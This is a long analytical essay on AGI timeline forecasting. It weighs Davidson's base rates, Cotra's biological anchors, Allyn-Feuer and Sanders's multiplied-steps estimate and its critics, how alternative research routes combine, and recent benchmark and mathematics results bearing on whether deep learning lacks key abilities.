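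Other critics doubt that the model was nearly right. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* (2026) argues that averaging several guesses helps only if the process behind them is sound. Multiplying five rough guesses, each wrong by a factor of two, usually gives an answer wrong by less than a factor of five, but if one guess has no connection to reality, neither does the answer. The paper's main example is the evolution hypothesis, because more than 90% of the computation that hypothesis counts took place in nematode worms.

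Alexander replies that the extreme hypotheses cancel out. Keeping only a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days barely changes the result. This is a good defence of the median, but not of the spread around it, which was too narrow. The model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as the median forecast of 2026. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, had already pointed out the likely reason. Cotra had treated several important growth rates as fixed instead of uncertain.

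David Schneider-Joseph makes a different criticism, which Alexander repeats in *Open Thread 422*. To estimate how far machine learning lagged behind the brain, Cotra compared other artificial devices with their natural counterparts, for example dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. Most of these comparisons would have given a similar answer in 2000 or 2040, so they contained almost no information about machine learning in 2020.

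The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky objected from the start that a new paradigm would probably make such calculations irrelevant. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence* argues that reasoning models proved him right, because they improve by computing for longer when someone uses them. GPT-5 probably used at most about ten times as much training compute as GPT-4, whereas each earlier generation had used about a hundred times as much as the last. Alexander regards this as a kink in a mostly smooth trend. He credits Yudkowsky with a simpler argument, that AGI would arrive before 2050 if deep learning succeeded early or someone found a better method. A forecaster who models only one route to AGI will tend to give dates that are too late.

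### Base rates against models of the mechanism

By the end of 2026 there have been 70 failed years, so Davidson's method with f at 1/300 puts the chance of AGI in 2027 at 1/370, or about 0.3%. The chance by the end of 2036 is 10/379, or 2.6%. In 2020 the chance by that date was 4%, mainly because there were 16 years left instead of ten. The chance over the next 16 years is still about 4%, so the forecast has hardly changed despite everything that happened between GPT-3 and today's coding agents.

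The rule is more responsive when it counts growth in compute. Davidson's central assumptions imply an even chance of AGI by the time the largest training run has grown tenfold about 27 times since 1956. By 2020 it had done so about 18 times. Measured compute, excluding gains from better algorithms, grows 3.6-fold a year. At that rate, there have been 3.3 more tenfold increases since 2020, and there would be another 5.6 by the end of 2036. The rule then puts the chance of AGI by that date at 5.6/(27 + 21 + 5.6), or about 10%. That is probably generous, because compute would have to grow a further 370,000-fold. It is also no higher than in 2020, when the same assumptions gave 7–13%, depending on future spending.

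The AI Futures Project, by contrast, thinks TED-AI is about as likely as not to arrive before 2028. Its forecasters use evidence that Davidson deliberately leaves out, such as what current systems can do and how fast they are improving. He acknowledges that some people consider this the most important evidence, and says his method is of little use when people can measure progress towards a goal directly, as engineers can with the number of transistors on a chip. In 2021 it was reasonable to think that nobody could do this for AGI. METR's time horizons and its study of Anthropic are imperfect measures, but ignoring them now discards too much evidence.

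People who prefer base rates can answer that detailed models go wrong too, as Cotra's did when she misjudged one growth rate. Comparing track records can't settle the matter because, as Sarma and colleagues point out, the field has no resolved AGI forecasts to test its methods against. A base rate at least shows how strong the evidence for a detailed forecast must be. To raise the probability of AGI by 2036 from 2.6% to 50%, a forecaster needs evidence that is 37 times as likely if AGI arrives by then as if it doesn't.

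That is less demanding than it sounds. With f at 1/300, the prior assigns a 79% probability to AGI taking more than another hundred years or never arriving, and AI that already does part of the work of AI research would be surprising if AGI were that far away. Ruling out those outcomes raises the chance of AGI by 2036 from 2.6% to 12%. Getting from 12% to 50% is harder, because the evidence has to favour AGI arriving in the next ten years over the few decades after them. Today's coding agents might exist in either case, so the forecaster needs an argument about whether progress will continue or stall.

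In *Forecasting transformative AI*, Holden Karnofsky, who helped found Open Philanthropy, called Cotra's method the best available way to estimate a date. He makes a more modest claim for it in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, where he agrees with most of the specific criticisms and values the method mainly for the limits it sets. If computing power is likely to pass several very demanding thresholds this century, anyone confident that AGI will take much longer has to explain why even that much computing power won't be enough.

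Even the most demanding threshold isn't a firm limit. *A concern about the evolutionary anchor* points out that repeating evolution would also mean simulating the environments animals evolved in, which could take far more computation than simulating their nervous systems. The threshold gives a reason to doubt that AGI is centuries away, but Cotra's model was much less useful for judging how soon it could arrive.

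## The case against early success, and how separate chances combine

Another way to judge how soon AGI could arrive is to list everything that would have to go right and estimate the chance of each. Ari Allyn-Feuer, who managed AI products at the drug company GSK, and Ted Sanders, a semiconductor physicist then working at OpenAI, did this in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) and arrived at 0.4%. The same year, researchers surveyed by Grace and colleagues gave a fairly similar milestone a 50% chance of arriving by 2047.

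Both men expected dramatic progress in AI over the next twenty years, and they put the chance of transformative AGI by 2100 at 41%. They wrote for a contest whose organiser, Open Philanthropy, had defined AGI roughly as AI that can do nearly all valuable work, including physical work, at human cost or less. A system that out-thought every scientist but cost $1,000 an hour wouldn't qualify, and neither would one that couldn't do physical jobs such as plumbing.

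### Ten steps to 0.4%

Each chance in the table assumes that the steps above it have succeeded.

| What has to happen by 2043 | Chance | Chance of getting this far |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers invent the algorithms | 60% | 60% |
| AGIs can learn faster than humans | 40% | 24% |
| Running an AGI costs under $25 an hour for the work of one human | 16% | 3.8% |
| Companies mass-produce cheap, good robots | 60% | 2.3% |
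| Production of chips and power grows massively | 46% | 1.1% |
| Regulation doesn't derail progress | 70% | 0.7% |
| AI itself doesn't cause a delay, for instance by warning people to slow down | 90% | 0.7% |
| War doesn't derail progress | 70% | 0.5% |
| Pandemics don't derail progress | 90% | 0.4% |
| Economic depression doesn't derail progress | 95% | 0.4% |

The algorithms have to let an AI learn nearly any human task with a realistic amount of time and computing power. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders give this only 60% because AI researchers have often predicted success too early, and because easier problems than this one are taking a long time. (A few theorists would put it near zero, since they think they have proved that human-like learning is intractable.)

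Fast learning is a separate step because practice takes time. Nobody can simulate traffic as exactly as a board game, so companies developing self-driving cars have had to send out fleets and pay people to label the cars' mistakes. If a system must see the consequences of one attempt before it makes the next, running thousands of copies speeds up learning only to a limited extent. If the algorithms arrive in 2038, only about five years remain to train AGIs for nearly every job, including physical ones such as swimming instructor.

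Allyn-Feuer and Sanders give the lowest chance to running costs falling to $25 an hour. They estimate that a brain performs 10²⁰ to 10²¹ operations a second, at least 100,000 times the commonly used figure of 10¹⁵. They think an early AGI might need anywhere from 10¹⁶ to 10²⁵ operations a second, and that chips probably couldn't perform enough of them for $25 an hour. Sanders also points out that plenty of people would steer a robot remotely for a dollar an hour, yet hardly any company hires them. He concludes that today's robot bodies aren't good enough for most jobs, whatever controls them.

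The last five chances allow for bad events that don't delay transformative AGI past 2043. The two men put the chance of a severe war by 2042 at 40%, but the chance that war delays transformative AGI past 2043 at 30%. They were thinking mainly of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, where TSMC made all the most advanced AI chips. Losing TSMC might cause a delay of only a few years, but they expected transformative AGI to come late in the period if it came at all, so that would often be enough to push it past 2043.

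### Objections to the multiplication

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders concede that multiplying ten probabilities almost always gives a low answer. Ten steps that each have a 90% chance of success have a combined chance of 35%, and at 80% each the combined chance is 11%. A forecaster who is slightly too cautious about every step is therefore far too cautious about the result.

Yudkowsky calls this the multiple-stage fallacy. In 2015 the election forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination. He gave Trump a 50% chance at each stage, or about 2% overall. *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016) quotes Yudkowsky's explanation that Silver probably judged the later stages using his existing beliefs about Trump, when he should have imagined what he would believe after watching Trump win the earlier ones.

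People also avoid assigning high probabilities. By late March 2016, prediction markets gave Trump about a 75% chance of winning the Republican nomination. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* calculates that this required roughly an 80% chance of winning enough delegates and then a 90% chance of winning at the convention. Someone who had read about overconfidence might have refused to write down either figure. Yudkowsky argues that a person who won't use such numbers can make anything look almost impossible.

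The multiplication is valid, because the chance that A and B both happen is always the chance of A times the chance of B given A. Defenders of the method add that Yudkowsky based his warning on only two examples, and that businesses routinely use the method to estimate how many visitors to a website will buy something. But the risk of misjudging a later step is much greater for AGI, because nobody can count how often a world with AGI algorithms goes on to produce cheap robots, whereas a business can count what thousands of visitors did at each stage.

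Allyn-Feuer and Sanders say they did adjust the later steps. They assumed that a world on course for transformative AGI would build chip factories much faster than we do now, and would face more danger from war and engineered pandemics but less from natural ones. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, thinks they didn't adjust enough. He argues that Taiwan would matter less if chip production had grown massively. He also argues that strict regulation would be less likely in a world that had already got past the algorithm and chip steps, because it would probably have slowed both. Sanders accepted that the figure for war may have relied too much on where chip factories are now.

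The alignment researcher Paul Christiano objected that several of the steps aren't really required, because progress on one can make up for a shortfall on another. He guesses that methods from 2013 could do more or less anything current machine learning does, given far more computing power and some fiddling. Suppose a project depends on five inputs, and each has an even chance of doing better than expected. The chance that all five do is 1 in 32, or about 3%. If the project needs only their total to be better than expected, the chance is 50%. Sanders replied that each of his chances already takes the earlier steps into account. That doesn't fully answer Christiano, because even with conditional probabilities, the estimate still requires every step to happen. The step about running costs does partly allow for trade-offs, though, because it covers a wide range of computing needs.

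Christiano also tested the brain estimate against self-driving cars, which used roughly 10¹⁴ operations a second. If driving takes even 1% of a brain, the estimate implies that a car needs at least 10¹⁸, yet the cars were starting to work. Sanders called this an excellent argument but answered that the cars still coped badly with unusual situations and unfamiliar roads. He said that cutting the brain estimate 10- to 100-fold would raise the 16% probability for running costs by 10 to 20 percentage points. The final probability would then be 0.7–0.9%.

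Ngo also objects that the list includes five kinds of bad luck and no good luck, and this objection changes the answer much more. He suggests three events that could make up for slow progress: an international race to AGI, an expensive AGI that makes key scientific breakthroughs, and an economic boom that greatly increases the field's funding. If each has a 5% chance of being enough, the total rises from 0.4% to about 14%. Sanders agreed that including such events gives much higher numbers and called it "very reasonable". The 5% is a guess, and Ngo admits that a world that misses the date would often miss it by decades, which is a lot for one event to make up. But even 1% for each gives a total of about 3%.

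Much of the remaining gap comes from the definition. If AGI only has to do intellectual work, at any price, the steps about robots and running costs drop out and the estimate is 4%. Dropping the step about growth in chips and power as well raises it to 9%. Sanders himself said that AGI by 2043 was far more likely than cheap, universal AGI by then.

### How the steps look in late 2026

The chance that researchers find the necessary algorithms by the end of 2043 depends on how many ideas are missing. The AI Futures Project would put it well above 60%, since it expects a SAR in 2027. If researchers must still find three ideas one after another, each taking ten years on average, the chance is only 24%. It would rise to 66% if AI doubled the speed of the search.

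Sanders doubted in 2023 that AI would speed up research this much. He reasoned that automating half the work of OpenAI's roughly 400 employees would be like having 800, and that they would soon run short of chips for experiments. METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI, which counts against his doubt. Tadepalli suspects that extra chips explain much of the speed-up, which is close to Sanders's view.

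Fast learning is already normal where a computer can supply the practice. A language model takes in far more text in a few months than a person could read in a lifetime. But feedback from the real world is still slow. Sanders's test for this was self-driving cars. He would become much more optimistic if they could learn new places quickly enough to spread across most countries by 2030, while wide use in the United States alone would be about what he expected.

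The figures for chips and costs now look too low. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* uses Epoch AI data in which the world's AI computing capacity doubles every seven months. At that rate it grows a thousandfold in under six years, although spending can't grow that fast for long. The programme also cites an analysis by Anders Cairns Woodruff, who argues that models haven't become more capable by becoming more expensive. Robots need more improvement, as the arms that LeCun's group tested in 2025 failed too often to satisfy most employers.

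Suppose a forecaster gives the algorithms 90%, fast learning 80%, running costs 60%, and chips and power 80%, and keeps the other estimates unchanged. Her overall probability is then 8%, twenty times the original. Even if she gave all four steps 100%, the 60% for robots and the 38% chance of avoiding all five derailments would limit it to 23%.

The limit is much higher for an AGI that does only intellectual work and arrives early. With her figures for algorithms and fast learning, and no requirement for robots, low prices or more chips, the probability is 27%. That figure still allows for twenty years of possible wars, pandemics and other trouble. If those risks are spread evenly, the chance of getting through any three years is about 86%, which raises the probability to 62% for a forecaster who expects success within three years. Sanders agrees that such events would be much less likely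 to prevent an AGI that turned out to be easy to build. The same list can therefore produce 0.4% or 62%, depending mostly on what counts as AGI and when the forecaster expects it.

### Adding up several routes

People who expect AGI soon often argue that the overall chance of success must be high, because researchers are trying several routes and only one has to work.

Suppose that scaled deep learning has a 60% chance of producing AGI by 2040, a different learning method 30%, and whole brain emulation 5%. These numbers are invented, but many people hold similar views. Adding them gives 95%, which is too high because it double-counts the cases in which more than one route works. If the routes are independent, the chance that all three fail is 0.4 × 0.7 × 0.95, or about 27%, so the chance that at least one works is about 73%.

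*disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* warns that this kind of argument can exaggerate a probability, just as a long list of steps can shrink it. Ten independent routes with a 5% chance each give a 40% chance that at least one works. If a forecaster writes 10% for each, the total is 65%, although 10% sounds almost as modest as 5%. People seldom do this calculation and just say that there are many ways to succeed, so nobody can see how much they have overestimated.

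Independence is also a doubtful assumption, because the routes may fail for the same reason. General intelligence might be harder to build than anyone thinks. Suppose there is a 40% chance that it is, and that the three routes would then have chances of success of 20%, 5% and 0%. For their overall chances to stay at 60%, 30% and 5%, the routes must have higher chances if the problem is easy.

| | Scaled deep learning | Different learning method | Brain emulation | At least one |
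|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problem is easy (60% likely) | 87% | 47% | 8% | 93% |
| Problem is hard (40% likely) | 20% | 5% | 0% | 24% |
| Overall | 60% | 30% | 5% | 66% |

The total falls from 73% to 66%, even though no single route has become less likely to work. If the two weaker routes could succeed only when scaled deep learning did, the total would be 60%. If no two routes could both succeed, it would be 95%. Any total between 60% and 95% is consistent with the same three forecasts, so forecasters can agree on the chance that each route succeeds and still disagree on the chance of AGI.

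Shared difficulty matters even more after a failure. Suppose scaled deep learning hasn't produced AGI by 2040. If the routes were independent, the chance that a different learning method had worked by then would still be 30%. In the example with shared difficulty, the failure raises the chance that the problem is hard from 40% to 80%, and the chance for the different method drops to 13%. The other routes are therefore less likely to succeed if scaling fails than their separate chances suggest.

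A shared cause raises the chance that every step on a list of required steps succeeds, while it lowers the chance that at least one of several alternative routes does. If two events each have a 50% chance and are independent, both happen 25% of the time and at least one happens 75% of the time. If they always happen together, both figures are 50%. A forecaster who ignores the link will therefore underestimate the chance that both happen and overestimate the chance that at least one does.

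### Working is different from winning

A route can have a fair chance of working but almost no chance of working first. Suppose the three routes have constant hazard rates of 6%, 3% and 0.3% a year and, for simplicity, are independent.

| Route | Hazard rate | Chance of working within ten years | Chance of being first within ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaled deep learning | 6% | 46% | 40% |
| Different learning method | 3% | 26% | 20% |
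| Brain emulation | 0.3% | 3% | 2% |

The middle column gives each route's chance of success if its team keeps working even after another route has succeeded. The last column gives each route's chance of succeeding first. There is a 39% chance that nobody succeeds within ten years.

Over a longer period, the chance that emulation works and the chance that it works first move further apart. If its hazard rate never changed and its researchers never gave up, emulation would be certain to work eventually. But in any year in which nobody has succeeded yet, its share of the total hazard is 0.3 out of 9.3, so its chance of ever being first is about 3%, no matter how long the first success takes.

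A late start has a similar effect. Suppose emulation is certain to work in 2045 and impossible before then, which is slightly more optimistic than Schons's central estimate. It would come first only if neither of the other routes succeeded from 2027 to 2044, and with the hazard rates above, the chance of that is 19%.

Estimating a date for each route and taking the earliest also biases the forecast towards early dates. Suppose two routes will both succeed in 2040, and a forecaster's estimate for each is equally likely to be ten years too early or ten years too late, with the two errors independent. She will report 2030 three times out of four, because only one of her estimates has to be that early. If AGI instead needed two inventions, both arriving in 2040, and she took the later estimate, she would report 2050 three times out of four. A model with several routes, each with several requirements,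 contains both errors, and it isn't obvious which is larger.

### What links the routes

All the routes need chips, so cheaper computing helps them all, and a war over Taiwan would set them all back. Their funding is linked too, since investors put billions into companies with untried methods during a boom that language models started. A crash would probably hurt those companies most, because they have little or nothing to sell.

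Ideas also transfer between routes. If Sutton's group finds a way for networks to keep learning without forgetting, the big AI companies will try to add it to their own models. That makes AGI more likely but reduces the chance that Sutton's route will reach it separately.

Competition for people has the opposite effect. Brain emulation is such a small field that a few good job offers from AI companies could slow it noticeably. If the leading route attracts so many researchers that the hazard rates of the other two halve, the chance of AGI within ten years falls from 61% to 54%, unless the new recruits speed up the leading route. To make up the loss, they would have to raise that route's hazard rate from 6% to about 7.5%. That seems achievable for very good researchers, but less so if the route is already short of chips rather than people.

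The leading route could also produce AI systems that do research on the other routes. If these AI researchers tripled every route's hazard rate, AGI would come much sooner, but each route would have nearly the same chance of being first as before. In practice, they would help some routes more than others. Emulation depends on slow laboratory work, so it would fall further behind methods that an AI can test on a computer. The companies that own the AI researchers would also choose what to assign them, and would probably start with their own models.

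A different learning method has the most to gain if scaled deep learning produces AI systems that are good at research but stalls before AGI. Companies would then have a reason to try other methods and a great deal of help in doing so. How quickly funding responds to a success or a failure is a separate question, but the AI researchers and chips would still exist. The 13% chance for a different method after scaling fails may be too low, because it accounts only for what the failure reveals about the difficulty of the problem and leaves out this added motive and help.

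## Whether the current route lacks something it cannot acquire

Critics of scaled deep learning have named several abilities that it lacks, and some of them built tests that the models of the day couldn't pass. A low score shows that a model lacks an ability now, but the critics usually make the stronger claim that more work on the same route will never supply it. The best evidence on that claim is how the scores changed afterwards.

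### Novel reasoning

François Chollet designed the ARC tests because he thought language models could only reuse patterns from their training data and would fail on puzzles with rules they hadn't seen. The scores supported this view for five years. GPT-3 got 0% on the first test in 2020, and the much more capable GPT-4o got about 5% in 2024.

| Test | What the solver has to do | Early score | GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 |
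|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 (2019) | Infer a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids | 5% (GPT-4o, 2024) | 98.5% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (2025) | The same, with several rules that interact | About 3% (o3, 2025) | 95.0% |
| ARC-AGI-3 (2026) | Learn to play unfamiliar games without instructions | 0.43% (GPT-5.5, 2026) | 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the software around the model |

Astra's scores on the first two tests come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. In ARC-AGI-3, a player must experiment to learn what the controls do and what counts as winning. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes how earlier models understood what a single action did but misunderstood the game as a whole. Astra wrote compact notes on the rules in a shorthand it made up, and used them to plan.

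Astra also learned from little experience, as Chollet's definition of intelligence requires. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, had tried the games on about 500 members of the public. According to *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra needed fewer actions than the median successful player on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected this kind of efficiency to keep separating people from AI. It doesn't call Astra an AGI, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals. But it is no longer true that these models can't work out a new rule.

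Reasoning models closed the gap on ARC-AGI-1, and both sides can claim this as support for their views. Models that only predict text still do badly on the test, so Chollet was right that more of the same training wouldn't be enough. But most supporters of scaling count reasoning models as part of their route.

### Original discovery

Every ARC puzzle and every FrontierMath problem has an answer that its designer knows. FrontierMath is a set of original mathematics problems that take specialists hours or days and whose answers a program can check. GPT-5 Pro solved 13% of the hardest part, Tier 4, in October 2025, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* gives 38% for GPT-5.4 Pro, and Astra reached 97.6%.

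These scores aren't perfectly comparable. In June 2026 Epoch AI addressed errors in 42% of the problems, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, so errors in the test caused part of the earlier limit. OpenAI also funded FrontierMath and can see many of the problems. That probably didn't inflate the earlier result much, since GPT-5.4 Pro solved 55% of the Tier 4 problems that OpenAI couldn't see and 25% of those it could.

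A stricter test uses problems that nobody has solved. The mathematician Thomas Bloom chose 68 of the most significant open questions posed by Paul Erdős, and each model got one attempt at each question, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours. The models had to write their proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that Astra solved two questions, while four other models solved none. Astra's total rose to five with bigger budgets and repeated attempts. The Lean requirement makes this harder than ordinary research, because a proof that takes 18 pages in English can take over a million lines in Lean.

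The companies' own efforts went further. In May 2026 an OpenAI model settled Erdős's unit distance conjecture. In September OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, about whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. Computational Complexity (2026), a blog on theoretical computer science, notes that the company fully formalized its results in Lean. In October OpenAI released more than 700 manuscripts at once. Mowshowitz reported that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt, and that it had solved or made progress on 372.

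On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis, from 1859, is a claim about where a certain function equals zero, which determines how regularly the prime numbers are spread. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that dozens of people compiled it, two tools confirmed that it proves the right statement, and several independent programs checked the proof itself.

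Claude's share of the discovery is harder to establish. Alpöge says he chose the two ideas to combine and found the right setting for them, and that Claude then "far outpaced me near the finish line" (announcement quoted in Borretti, 2026, *Re*). *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!* (Marcus, 2026) concludes that current AI couldn't have done it alone. That may be true of this proof, but OpenAI's single-prompt results show that human guidance isn't always necessary.

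This question comes up often on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* page on open problems. One team that used AI to solve an algebra problem said it would be practically impossible to clearly separate its own reasoning from the AI's. In September Epoch AI added the label "human + AI" for such cases.

It is also unclear how new the proof's ideas are. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that the leading mathematician Terence Tao said in March that a proof would need either a new type of mathematics or a new link between distant areas. Nobody yet understands the proof well enough to say which it contains. In *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard says "we don't even know why the theorem is true". So AI can make original discoveries in mathematics, but we don't yet know whether it can produce a new way of thinking about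 a subject.

### Learning on the job

No widely used test measures whether an AI gets better at a job over months, as a new employee does. ARC-AGI-3 measures this kind of learning over a shorter period. Astra scored lower on it when it could carry forward only the notes it chose to write, and higher when the software also preserved its hidden reasoning and condensed long histories. The higher score is arguably the fairer comparison with people, since they remember their own reasoning too.

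The 37-point difference came entirely from giving the model better external memory, without changing its weights. That counts against Richard Sutton's view that forming new concepts requires changing the weights, at least for concepts simple enough to write down. But an experienced nurse or negotiator knows a great deal that she couldn't write down. This gap has narrowed a lot for learning that takes hours, but nobody has good evidence either way for learning that takes months.

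### Perception and reliability

Google researchers built *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) from questions that are easy for people but that at least one model in an earlier panel had got wrong. One question is how many of several pictured mugs have no steam rising from them. The five best models answered 96–98% of questions correctly on a single try. The questions come in 136 families of four similar ones, and to pass a family, a model had to answer all four correctly four times each. The five models passed 86% of families on average, and the best, GPT-6.2 Astra, passed 92%.

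We can't conclude that people are more reliable, because nobody gave them the repeated test. Individual people got 90.8% of the original questions right, even after the researchers had dropped questions that fewer than three out of four people solved. At that rate, a person whose errors were independent would get all four questions in a family right only 68% of the time, even with one try at each.

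Errors in visual perception caused 73% of wrong answers, mostly through misjudged positions and miscounted objects. That share is partly due to the choice of questions, 58% of which include an image. But extra reasoning, which closed the gap on ARC, hardly helps with visual perception. When Kelly and colleagues cut the reasoning effort of Gemini 4 Carbon from high to low, its score fell from 97.5% to 55.1% on mathematical and algorithmic families, but only from 69.9% to 66.8% on vision.

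That would look like a real limit if longer reasoning were the only way forward, but something else is quickly improving the models' vision. GPT-6 Astra passed 74% of the vision families, and GPT-6.2 Astra, released a couple of months later, passed 90%. Claude Fable went from 31% in version 5.1 to 62% in version 5.2.

The remaining failures also look more like scattered blind spots than a missing ability. When one of the top twelve models failed in a family of four questions, it usually failed on just one and answered the other three correctly every time. These failures still matter for automation, because when GPT-6.2 Astra gets a question wrong, it usually gets it wrong on every attempt, so asking again doesn't help. *HumanSightBench* (2026), another new test of visual perception, also selects questions that are difficult for models, so neither test can show how often such errors happen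 in ordinary work.

### Physical skill

Robots are much further behind. The BEHAVIOR Challenge in late 2025 gave simulated two-armed robots 50 household tasks, such as tidying a room, that require moving around, handling objects and completing many steps in order. The winning team scored 26%, with partial credit for unfinished tasks. That result is a year old, and robots have probably improved since, but from a low starting point. Robots also have no equivalent of the internet's text to learn from, so developers have to collect most of the data themselves.

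This gap remains open, though it matters much less for an AGI that only has to do intellectual work.

### Whether skill at checkable tasks carries over

A proof checker scores proofs exactly and with little compute, and its scores are hard to game, so developers can use reinforcement learning to train a model on millions of problems. For a business plan or a diagnosis, they have to rely on people's ratings or another model's judgement, which are noisier and easier to game.

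Marcus therefore expects success in mathematics to transfer poorly. He points out that the Riemann proof relied on Lean and on a library of over two million lines of formal mathematics, and that medicine and business have no equivalent. Lean is a symbolic system, so he can also count the proof as support for the hybrid systems he favours. Williams thinks AI could solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding.

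OpenAI's results for Astra show a gap of this kind. The model scored 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, but 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, a test of computer use, and 41.4% on AutomationBench, which covers professional work. Its predecessor scored 18.1% on AutomationBench, so performance on messier work is improving too. But these tests still have definite scores, and METR's exercise in designing evaluations, which the models failed, is closer to open-ended work.

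Eliezer Yudkowsky draws the boundary in nearly the same place as Marcus but finds it alarming. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes his view that the methods should make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", which includes making better AI. His main disagreement with Marcus is about how much of AI research can be tested in this way. Researchers can measure whether a change makes training cheaper, but they have no such test for deciding which unproven idea deserves two years of work.

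### The argument that learning human-like intelligence is intractable

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), Iris van Rooij and five colleagues argue that no practical method can learn human-like intelligence from data, which would make the scores irrelevant.

They imagine an engineer who can draw perfect examples of human behaviour, each pairing a situation with something a person might do in it. She needs a learning method that takes these examples and produces a program of limited size. The program doesn't have to be good. It only has to choose human-like behaviour slightly more often than random guessing would. They then prove that such a method can't be efficient in general, meaning that its running time must grow faster than any fixed power of n, the length of a situation's description. The proof has three steps:

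1. Take a problem that the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara studied in 2022. Given examples from an unknown source, decide whether some short program predicts them perfectly or no short program does noticeably better than chance. Hirahara proved that this is NP-hard, so an efficient solution would also solve a huge class of problems that nearly all computer scientists believe have none.
2. Suppose the engineer had an efficient learning method. Run it on Hirahara's examples and test the resulting program on new ones.
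3. If the program beats chance, the answer is "some short program predicts them". If it doesn't, the answer is "none does". The learning method would therefore solve an NP-hard problem efficiently.

The proof requires the method to work for every possible source of examples, including those built to be as hard as possible. Michael Guerzhoy made this objection in a 2024 reply, *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable*. Human behaviour is one particular source, and van Rooij and her colleagues don't show that it is among the hard ones. Guerzhoy thinks a repaired proof would need to define "human-like" precisely and account for how any real learning system favours some patterns over others. Micah Goldblum and colleagues had earlier answered similar theorems by showing that real data is far simpler in structure than the theorems assume,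 and that neural networks favour simple structure.

Worst-case results of this kind have been poor guides to engineering. Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest proved decades ago that training a network of three artificial neurons is NP-hard, yet companies now train networks with billions of adjustable numbers.

Nobody has proved human behaviour to be an easy source to learn from either, but the theorem's target is very low. A language model choosing among 100,000 tokens predicts human text far better than chance, so at least one large part of human behaviour is learnable. The theorem also describes how difficulty grows with n and gives no limit for any particular size. It is a sound result about learning in general, but it provides almost no evidence against the current route.

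### Whether automated researchers could find what is missing

Supporters of the current route expect automated researchers to find whatever it lacks. Khurram Javed objects that current systems can't form new concepts from experience. If he is right, and inventing a new learning method requires that ability, automated researchers built on these systems couldn't invent the method that would provide it.

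This is too strong as a claim about what is possible. Inventors don't need the ability they are building. The people who made AlphaZero couldn't beat it at Go, and evolution produced brains without understanding anything. A search needs only a source of varied ideas and a way to recognise good ones. In Google DeepMind's 2025 system AlphaEvolve, a language model proposed changes to programs and automatic tests selected the best. AlphaEvolve made one operation used in training Google's Gemini models 23% faster, which shortened training by 1%.

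That is a useful gain but nowhere near a new paradigm, perhaps because of how such a search selects ideas. If new learning methods do worse than language models at first, as Javed expects, a search that keeps only the ideas that currently score best would discard them. Running each idea at a larger scale before judging it would help, but would use a lot of chips. Automated researchers therefore need the taste to persist with an idea that scores worse at first, and the evidence is weakest for this kind of judgement.

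People could supply that judgement, as Alpöge did when he chose the direction and left much of the rest to Claude. So even if the circularity argument is correct, AI's lack of judgement would slow the search but not stop it. Suppose AI instantly did all the work that doesn't need human judgement. If human judgement is a fifth of the work, the search could go at most five times as fast, and the median wait for three missing ideas would fall from 27 years to about five. If it is half, the search could go at most twice as fast, and the wait would fall to 13 or 14 years. Nobody has measured what share of the work needs human judgement.

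### Observations that would move each side

People who think a new method is necessary should change their minds if an AI agent that had spent six months in a job clearly outperformed a new copy of itself that had all its notes. They should also change their minds if a model trained only on text from before 2017 came up with the transformer, the network design that Google researchers published that year and that underlies today's language models. An automated researcher that invented a learning method good enough for its developers to adopt would settle much of the dispute, particularly if nobody had told it where to look.

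Supporters of the current route would have reason to worry if vision scores stopped rising for several generations of models while mathematics scores stayed near the maximum. It would be a stronger warning if a company handed most of its research to AI and, a year later, had faster versions of its old methods but no new ones. METR could also repeat its exercise in designing evaluations. If its staff still find nothing they can use at the end of 2027, after another year of rapid progress on checkable tasks, the case for a missing ability will be considerably stronger.

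## What surveys and track records show

For lack of better evidence, many people rely on expert opinion. Researchers have surveyed experts about human-level AI since the early 1970s, but only a few surveys have asked which research route would achieve it.

### Which route experts expected

For *How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (2010), Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel surveyed 21 people at AGI-09, a March 2009 conference for researchers who work directly on AGI. They asked which technical work should come first, with options including neural networks, probability theory, uncertain logic, evolutionary learning and a large hand-coded store of knowledge. Probability theory got the most support of any single technique, but no technique had strong support from more than a few people. Most respondents preferred to integrate many approaches.

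The survey is weak evidence for hybrid systems. Its sample was tiny, and Ben Goertzel, who co-authored it, favours an integrated design. It also took place in 2009, when neural networks had produced few impressive results. Their breakthrough in image recognition came three years later.

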